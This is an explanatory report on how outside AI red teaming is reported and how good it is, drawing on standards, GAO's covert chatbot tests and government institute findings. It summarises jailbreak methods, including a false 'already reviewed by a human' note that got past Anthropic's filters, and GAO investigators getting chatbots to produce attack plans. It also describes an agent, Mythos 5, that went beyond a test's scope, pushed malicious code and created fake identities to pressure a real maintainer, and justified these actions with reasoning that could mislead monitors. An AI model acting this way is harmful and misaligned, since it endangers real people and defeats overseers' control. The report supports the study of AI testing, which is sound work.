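Most existing guidance on reporting covers benchmarks, and red teamers have to borrow from it. The main US example is NIST's voluntary draft guide AI 800-2, on which NIST took comments until 31 March 2026. The draft covers three stages: defining an objective and choosing benchmarks that fit it, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

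The draft concentrates on what a model can do. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from researchers at Princeton University, argues that accuracy is not a sufficient objective and asks NIST to give reliability more weight. Reliability also matters for attacks. A jailbreak that works every time and one that works once in fifty tries both prove that a flaw exists, but they need different fixes and probably different deadlines.

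*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results, but three of its rules would suit red teamers. Evaluators who adjust their prompts as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. They should check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. They should also score every model by the same criteria, even if each model needs different prompts to perform at its best.

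STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, covers how developers report chemical and biological risk tests in the reports they publish with their models. Under the standard, a developer should explain how a test relates to a particular threat, how it built and scored the test, and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. It should also report the model's performance alongside a baseline, such as human experts' performance on the same questions, and explain how the results affected its decisions. Other guidance rarely includes this last item, which is very useful because a reader can better interpret a score of 55% if they know that the developer would have delayed release at 60%.

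STREAM began with benchmarks too, so it doesn't cover new attacks that testers invent during a test. ISED Canada, whose guide comes closest to covering that work, asks evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the system and its settings, the limits on interpretation and any conflicts of interest. They should explain whether a result represents a typical user asking once or a determined user rewording the question hundreds of times. If a model graded the outputs, they should state its version, give its prompt and report how many of its verdicts people checked.

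Even this minimum doesn't include the number of testers, their experience or the hours they worked. A benchmark gives much the same score whoever runs it, so there is little reason for general guidance to cover staff, but the results of red teaming depend on who does it. No current standard seems to cover the reporting of AI red teaming specifically, and the international one that Singapore proposed in April 2026 will take time. Until then, a buyer could reasonably ask for ISED Canada's items, the three missing details about testers, and the written record of scope and restrictions that CHECK already requires of penetration testers.

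### What developers and testers publish

Readers often learn about an outside tester's work from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. The developer decides how much of the tester's work to quote there. Reports that testers publish themselves are usually a better source, but they disclose different details. METR described its access to GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits on what it could publish, while Dziemian and colleagues gave the number of people, attempts and successes in their contest. A reader would want both kinds of detail about the same test.

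Researchers have scored what developers promise more thoroughly than what developers report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, it gives the score, the passages that support it, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can see the basis for each score.

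The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Each of those commitments already appeared in some company's policy, so lack of knowledge can't explain the whole gap.

Two of the weak areas affect red teaming. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without attaching a measurable condition. An outside tester can report that an attack works 2% of the time, but readers can't tell whether that exceeds the company's limit if the company never set one. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which is what open-ended red teaming does best.

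For these figures, Stelling and colleagues gave credit for the presence of a commitment, not its quality, and the scoring involved judgement. A company may also test more or less than it promises. Policies change too, and some commitments had become weaker over time. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from an unjustified weakening.

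Testers also have to pass their findings to the developer, and information goes missing there too. Longpre and colleagues found that the flaw-reporting forms they surveyed had between seven fields, on an OpenAI form, and 53, on a form from the research organisation MITRE. A long form helps whoever has to repair the flaw but discourages people from filling it in. Longpre and colleagues designed their own form to avoid this trade-off. It starts with a few questions about the type of flaw, then shows only the fields that apply. It has six required fields and covers 22 kinds of information, more than any of the other forms.

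They also found that organisations that receive a flaw report don't share it with others by default. A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on many companies' models therefore has to report it separately to each developer, on a different form each time, and some developers may never hear of it.

### The government's covert test of chatbots

In November 2026, the US press reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, had got four popular chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks. According to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026), the investigators posed as ordinary users. They therefore had no special access, but the companies also couldn't prepare for the test or choose who carried it out.

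GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes tests that GAO investigators ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. They tested two with a bombing scenario and two with an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in under 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

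GAO did better on some of the eleven items than the headlines suggest. It stated the threat, the time limit on its result and that safeguards had blocked some attempts. It checked whether the plans were viable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the experts included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. Having an expert judge whether a plan would work is a much stronger check than having an AI grader look for forbidden words.

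The public also can't see the model versions or specific results, which GAO redacted to prevent misuse, and GAO's summary of the findings gives no count of prompts or refusals. A user who gets through after three refusals and one who gets through after 300 refusals and several suspended accounts could both take less than 12 hours, but the second would need much more determination and would give the company many more chances to notice.

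GAO ran each test once and assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios at random. A single success shows that something can happen but gives almost no information about how often, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. The results couldn't rank the four chatbots even if GAO had named them, because two of them faced a different task from the other two. Anonymity therefore matters less than it seems to. The lack of version information is a bigger problem, because all four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests, and outsiders can't check this without knowing which versions GAO tested.

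GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said that the chatbots had combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The argument for concern rests mostly on this comparison, so readers would need to know whether GAO timed anyone who attempted the task without AI or relied on its experts' estimates. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, told reporters that the technology can be dangerous and that its misuse is a growing risk. The tests support the first claim well, but one round of testing can't show that the risk is growing.

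A month earlier, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* had reported that three in five AI models failed a test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. "Failed" could mean that a model wrote one forbidden sentence or that it produced a usable plan, so the figure may not be more precise than GAO's, even though it sounds that way. The share of failures would probably be much higher under the first rule. Headlines seldom include the scoring rule, which readers need in order to compare the two tests.

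### Reasons to withhold details, and how far they reach

The most serious reason for secrecy is that details help attackers, which is why GAO made its redactions. ISED Canada warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a step-by-step guide to misusing the model. It advises evaluators to withhold anything in the method or test set that could help someone misuse the model, and to check what a reader could infer from what they do publish.

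The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold prompts, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of testers, their hours, the number of attempts or the conflicts of interest, because an attacker can't learn what to type from these. Some details are borderline. Naming the weakest model would direct attackers to it, and even a success rate might encourage someone to persist. But a tester who cites security should be able to explain how each withheld item would help an attacker.

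Secrecy also keeps a test useful. If evaluators publish their questions, developers may train later models on them, either deliberately or because the questions end up in their training data collected from the internet. Scores then rise even though the models handle new questions no better. Similarly, a developer can block the exact wording of a published jailbreak without fixing the weakness it exploits.

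A tester can publish some attacks, withhold others, and compare how well the two groups work on the next version. Suppose 200 attacks each work 20% of the time, and the tester publishes half of them. On the next version, the published ones work 2% of the time and the withheld ones 15%. The developer has made the system slightly better in general and much better at passing the published test. ISED Canada notes that developers can also generate new training examples from whatever evaluators release, so evaluators need to withhold a large share for the method to work, though how large is still in dispute.

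The other solution is for a trusted body to keep the test private and run it. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a scheme in which NIST tests models on data that their developers haven't seen. The scheme starts with image analysis in scientific fields, which is very different from red teaming, but a government institute could keep a private collection of attacks in the same way. Readers would then have to trust the institute's description of its test.

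A testing firm that spent two years building attack software doesn't want to give it to competitors. The small vendor behind CLS Labs' *NIST AI RMF Use Case Profile* (2026) has a policy of not disclosing its proprietary method while being transparent about its published results. It names the five factors in its severity score, including how deeply an attack compromises the system and how well it evades detection. This policy is reasonable for attack software but discloses slightly too little about scoring, because a client can't act on a severity score without knowing how the firm combines the five factors, and a competitor gains little from learning it.

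Clients have reasons for confidentiality too. A retailer doesn't want the public to read about a flaw in its refund system before its engineers have fixed it, and a test report may contain customers' orders and addresses. The testing firm can address both problems without keeping the whole report secret, by removing personal data and delaying publication of a flaw until the client has had a fixed time to repair it. The permanent publication bans in some contracts protect the client's reputation more than its customers. Kalkar and colleagues accept strict confidentiality rules but would not let the assessed company withhold necessary evidence or suppress important findings.

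These reasons for withholding cover attack prompts, private test questions, unrepaired flaws, personal data and the firm's software. Nearly all of the eleven items can still be published. Outsiders can't repeat the test without the withheld material, so someone they trust has to be able to check it for them.

### Different amounts for different readers

ISED Canada divides readers into three groups. The public should be told enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse a model. Trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need full details of the vulnerabilities to fix them. GAO roughly followed this pattern with its chatbot tests, releasing a redacted account to the public and sharing its findings with the companies that asked for them.

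Kalkar and colleagues work the idea out in more detail for independent verification organisations, the assessors that California plans to designate:

| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The assessed company, and the body that designates assessors | The full report and its supporting record |
| A regulator or court | The same, where the company has to correct something |
| A panel or arbitrator settling a dispute | The parts that bear on the dispute |
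| A business that uses another company's model | Results for its own use of the model, without the developer's secrets |
| Certification bodies, standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns from many assessments |
| The public | A statement of what the assessment covered, its overall result and its limits |

The retailer would benefit from the fourth row. It probably licenses the model its assistant runs on, so some of the evidence about a flaw belongs to the model's developer and some to the retailer. Each would learn what it needs to fix its own part.

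The scheme gives the public fairly little information. A public statement could give an overall result and some limits but omit the hours, the attempts and the scoring rule, all of which are usually safe to publish. It would be better for the statement to include every item on the list unless the assessor gives a reason for leaving it out. Bodies that certify testers would also need more than anonymous patterns to check a particular firm's work. Under this scheme, only the designating body could do that routinely. NCSC already can, because it may ask for any CHECK report.

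Readers at the bottom of the table depend on those above them to notice when a public statement is more favorable than the full report. The designating body is the natural choice to compare the two, and could do so for a random sample. Kalkar and colleagues add two rules that make a misleading statement harder to write. Unresolved disputes between the company and the assessor would stay visible in the record. "Insufficient evidence" would also be a valid conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding evidence. The assessor would list separately what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess.

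### Writing down the plan before the test

A tester can fully disclose its methods after a test and still have chosen the rules after seeing the results. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time. There is a 36% chance that the first 20 attempts all fail, and a firm that wants to please its client could stop there and truthfully report no successes. If the firm had committed to 200 attempts, the chance of reporting none would be about one in 28,000. A firm could also choose how to score ambiguous cases after seeing them, which can change the success rate by many percentage points. Testers should decide how to count such cases before testing begins.

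Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to record a plan before they begin. The plan would state the question, the system version, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. It would specify what access the assessors need, where and for how long. Assessors could change the plan if they documented and justified the change. The assessors' report would separate the results of planned tests from anything they found by exploring.

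Red teamers might fairly object to a fixed plan that lists attacks, because it would turn their work into a benchmark and stop them from changing course when something looks odd, which they see as their value. The retailer's firm could instead commit to the 20 forbidden actions, 100 attempts at each, the scoring rule and the number of hours, and leave its testers free to invent the attacks. It could also set aside a third of the time for exploration with no targets. The retailer should repair flaws found in that time as quickly as any others, but the firm shouldn't count those successes in the 2%, because its testers would have been looking wherever the system seemed weakest.

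A client can also use a plan to prepare for the test. If the assistant's developer reads the plan a week early, it can patch those 20 actions and nothing else. The firm could avoid this by lodging the plan with its accreditor or by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the plan's text. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, but anyone who receives the plan after the test can recalculate the code and confirm that the firm didn't alter the plan. Publishing a hash costs almost nothing and would work for a small firm with no accreditor.

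Advance plans are less help against a firm that runs the whole test twice and publishes only the better result. To catch that, someone has to keep a register of every plan and follow up on those without a report. The body that designates assessors could do this easily, because it would already receive the full record of each assessment. No such body exists in the ordinary market where the retailer buys its tests, so the retailer's best protection is to ask for the plan before paying for any testing.

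## What the record shows about the quality of outside testing

Outside testers have found serious flaws in products from the AI developers with the most resources. The published accounts show what skilled testers can do, but they provide little evidence of how good the typical tester is, because hardly anyone publishes the flaws that testers missed.

### Flaws that two government institutes found

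The most detailed accounts concern the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed). In July 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws but at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the systems the agent had access to and to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

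CAISI's team had experts in both cybersecurity and AI agents. A conventional penetration tester might have found the same two flaws but reported them as harmless, and a tester who only wrote jailbreaks might have missed them.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described ways to get malicious content into or out of the product without triggering its moderation system. OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. UK AISI then attacked the new versions. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have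 noticed and banned a real attacker.

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers, the filters it uses to block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a simple attack that could bypass the filters completely, in which testers added a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched this flaw. Another jailbreak encoded the harmful conversation in a way that the filters didn't detect. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards because a patch for that one jailbreak would have left similar ones working.

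These flaws were almost certainly real, since the companies had no reason to invent them and changed their products to fix them. But the companies wrote the only detailed accounts. NIST and UK AISI confirmed the work in short statements and referred readers to the companies' posts. Neither post gives the hours the institutes spent or the number of reports that turned out to be wrong.

The institutes also had far better access than most testers. They saw prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without safeguards, and details of how the safeguards worked. Anthropic showed them its filters' scores for each attempt, and OpenAI turned off account bans. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for attackers to discover without this access. A firm with equally skilled staff but only an ordinary customer account would probably have found fewer failures.

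The problem has persisted despite the repairs. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems.

### Several testers, one product

Several outside teams examined ChatGPT Agent, which makes it the best available case for comparing testers. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours. It also criticised the product for relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could leave the product exposed if the monitoring failed. Biology testers produced 16 submissions that exceeded the risk threshold.

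CAISI found a way to take over a user's session in a product that might have seemed fairly secure from FAR.AI's count alone. This doesn't show that CAISI's testers were better, because CAISI looked for security flaws in the software around the model, while UK AISI's dozen-plus reports covered biological safeguards in GPT-5 as well. OpenAI doesn't give CAISI's hours, so readers can't calculate how many flaws it found per hour. Lists of what each team found in the same part of the product would be much more useful than counts, because readers could use the overlap to estimate how many flaws all the teams missed.

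OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published their findings on 27 August. Neither company is a neutral tester, because each competes with the other, chose its own tests and knew its own models much better than the other's. They also relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models to run the tests, so the results don't show what customers would have seen.

In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that o3 resisted jailbreaks better than Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies rated o3 well, but for different things, so this is weak evidence that their methods agree. Anthropic's results do suggest that it was willing to publish findings that favoured a competitor.

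OpenAI's test of factual accuracy shows why the choice of measure matters. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 24 right, and another answers 90 and gets 60 right. The second model gets more right, but it also gets 30 wrong, compared with six for the first. Two equally skilled testers with the same access could rank these models in opposite orders if one counted correct answers and the other counted mistakes.

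Government institutes have also run joint tests, but they divided the work in a way that limits what the tests show about agreement. Adan and colleagues examined the three published exercises of the institutes' international network and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while other members contributed tasks, translations and annotations. To measure agreement, at least two institutes would have to run the same test separately and compare their results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's new guidance covers the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria used to score them, both of which can make results differ. If two institutes used the same settings and criteria and still got different results, skill or access would be a more plausible explanation.

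### The American and Singaporean pilots

In the pilot of NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), testers checked whether each application could do what its developer intended, red teamers tried to make it break its rules, and members of the public used it in more ordinary conditions. NIST chose harmless tasks, such as discussing television programmes without giving away the plot. A spoiler stands in for information that a system should protect, so organisers can recruit red teamers from the public and study successful attacks without spreading anything dangerous.

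Testing an application in three ways can also reveal what each kind of testing misses. For example, red teamers might fail to extract a spoiler that an ordinary viewer gets by accident. But NIST designed the pilot to assess applications rather than testers, so it doesn't show which red teamers were most skilled.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot was closer to the commercial market. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI. The organisers concluded that testers should choose which risks to test based on how an organisation uses an application, and that nobody had the right test data ready at the start. They advised testers to look at an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output, and to use AI judges only with skill and caution.

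These lessons are useful to anyone commissioning a test. The retailer with the customer-service assistant, for instance, should expect its testers to spend part of their time building realistic orders and complaints. But the pilot could not rank the firms, because they worked on different applications. If one firm reports eight flaws in a bank's chatbot and another reports two in a hospital's, either the first firm is better or the bank's chatbot has more flaws. Organisers could separate these explanations by having each of the 16 firms test four of the applications, but that would take 64 tests instead of about 17.

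### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI lost control of one of its own tests. The test measured how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks by having them try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. They gave the models open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

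In ten of the runs, the models took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it.

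The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. Staff discovered it only when a general security alert picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They then stopped all the runs within an hour.

UK AISI has some of the world's most capable red teamers, so a lack of attack skill is an unlikely explanation. It made mistakes in running the test:

- It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough.
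- Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the runs as they happened.
- Some prompts contained errors that made the task look impossible without going beyond its intended scope.
- Staff had not told the models to leave outside people and systems alone.

The errors in the prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because some models went out of bounds even when they had the right instructions for solving the task.

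Poor containment also made the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 11% to 35%. But they were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. One agent's unsanctioned actions could therefore have made others more likely to take such actions.

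Anthropic has had similar trouble with outside testing. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems four times during tests that an outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of these incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, including those containing the fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff noticed the gap only while collecting material for METR to review. Preparing for an outside review can evidently improve a company's own checks.

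### What the October investigations found

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the July incident on 23 October. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the worst run from a point just before the attack. Another AI model simulated the responses of websites and people, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach the real internet. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

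After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%, but even 4% is too high for a test that can reach real people.

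A testing firm therefore can't rely on written instructions to keep its AI agents within bounds, or on asking them beforehand whether an action is acceptable. Reading an agent's reasoning is not enough either. In the replays, Mythos 5 often justified its attack with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, though many human programmers also use such tools. Such reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's earlier analysis of a separate incident of its own. One of the company's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions in that incident, because the model's reasoning made them look justified.

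The two investigations studied the same behaviour, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which could come from better training or from recognising tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think test recognition may partly explain the improvement in Anthropic's Opus 5.5. If so, these tests may underestimate how often the model would attack in real use.

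Differences in access probably explain little of the disagreement, since small groups at both organisations could read the unredacted transcripts. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately, because they shared and discussed their findings. Neither was neutral, since Anthropic would look better if the fault lay mainly with the test and UK AISI would look better if it lay mainly with the model. METR has agreed to review the incident independently, which should help.

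The choice of question can change a test's result, even within one team. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in their replays frequently attacked despite saying, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions in just three models. A second team that asked only that question would have reported a much less widespread problem.

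### Running tests safely

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing around 1 October. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments.

It has also moved some tests into full simulations. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that, before release, GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Simulation is safer because it puts no real person at risk, but a model may notice that its surroundings are fake and behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust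 the results. Testers who need a more realistic environment can give their agents access to a few approved addresses instead of the open internet.

The retailer should consider this too, because its testing firm may use AI agents to attack the customer-service assistant. An agent that can't trick the refund tool might try the payment company's systems or send a fake message to a real employee. Before signing the contract, the retailer should ask which addresses the agents can reach, who will watch them and how quickly that person can stop them. CREST's accreditation for firms that use AI in penetration testing may be relevant because it includes requirements on responsible AI use.

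### Whether accreditation predicts results

No published study appears to show that accredited firms or certified testers find more flaws than others, in AI red teaming or in penetration testing. CREST and Singapore accredited their first AI testing firms only this year, so the lack of evidence for AI is unsurprising. Penetration testing has had accreditation schemes for much longer, but the people who run them mostly see finished reports, which don't show the flaws that testers missed.

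The closest evidence comes from a related task, reviewing code for security flaws. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. The study is old, and experience is not the same as a certificate, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a tester with an impressive CV has a high detection rate.

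Even if accredited firms reported more flaws, accreditation might not be the reason. Accredited firms may attract richer clients, who pay for longer tests and give better access. In a fair comparison, accredited and unaccredited firms would test the same systems with the same time and access.

### Why misses rarely become public

When a tester finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, both have reason to publicize the work, the tester to attract clients and the developer to show that it takes safety seriously. A flaw the tester missed usually becomes visible only if someone else finds it later, and that person may not know who tested the system before. The developer might know, but has little reason to announce that its tester missed something.

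Publishing successes more often than misses can make a weak tester look respectable. If half of all successful tests became public but only 5% of misses did, a tester who finds 30% of serious flaws would appear to succeed in 81% of the published cases. A tester who finds 90%, three times as many, would appear to succeed in 99%.

Some successes also stay secret, because a contract forbids publication or the developer hasn't fixed the flaw. The public record therefore probably understates how many flaws outsiders have found and overstates how reliably they find them. The July incident is a rare published failure, and UK AISI deserves credit for disclosing it. But it was a failure to contain a test, so it doesn't show how many flaws the institute misses.

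Developers could fill part of this gap with little extra work. Whenever a serious flaw was found, they could check which earlier tests had covered that part of the system and record whether each tester had missed the flaw or had lacked the access to find it. OpenAI could have done this for the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but it didn't report in its account whether earlier testers had examined the same components. Over a few years, developers could use such records to calculate a rough miss rate for each kind of test, though the rate would leave out flaws that nobody found.

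### A study that would measure quality directly

A better study would have many firms test the same systems, in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems could be a copy of the retailer's assistant, a coding agent and a chatbot that gives medical information, with about 30 flaws between them. Every firm would get the same fee and hours, and the people scoring the reports would not know which firm wrote them.

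The study would need far more firms than any existing scheme has accredited for AI testing. If firms' detection rates have a standard deviation *σ* and the organisers want to detect an average gap of *δ* between accredited and unaccredited firms, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is a guess, and a gap of 15 points, each group needs 28 firms. If the organisers compared Singapore's five accredited firms with five others, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 35 points or more. Planting more flaws would reduce the role of luck in each firm's score, but it wouldn't make up for having too few firms.

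The organisers could measure the effect of access at the same time. Each firm would test some randomly chosen systems with only a customer account, and the others with the logs and system instructions as well. Comparing each firm's results under the two conditions would separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The organisers could also randomise the number of testing hours.

To see whether firms run tests safely, the organisers could put decoys just outside the permitted scope, such as a fake payment company and an invented employee's email account. Contact with a decoy would harm no one, but it would show that a firm had failed to control its people or its AI agents. Firms would behave most naturally if they didn't know which client was part of the study, so they could agree in advance to receive one disguised job during the year. The organisers would pay for it at the normal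 rate.

If two testers at each of 56 firms worked for a week, the study would take 112 working weeks of testing, plus the time to build the systems. That is expensive for an accreditor but affordable for a government or a group of large insurers. The organisers should register their plan and publish every result, including the number of firms that withdrew, since weak firms would have the most reason to leave. Some of the planted flaws should be based on real ones that developers have since fixed, such as the false note that got past Anthropic's filters. Otherwise, the study would measure only whether firms can find the kinds of flaws its organisers thought of.
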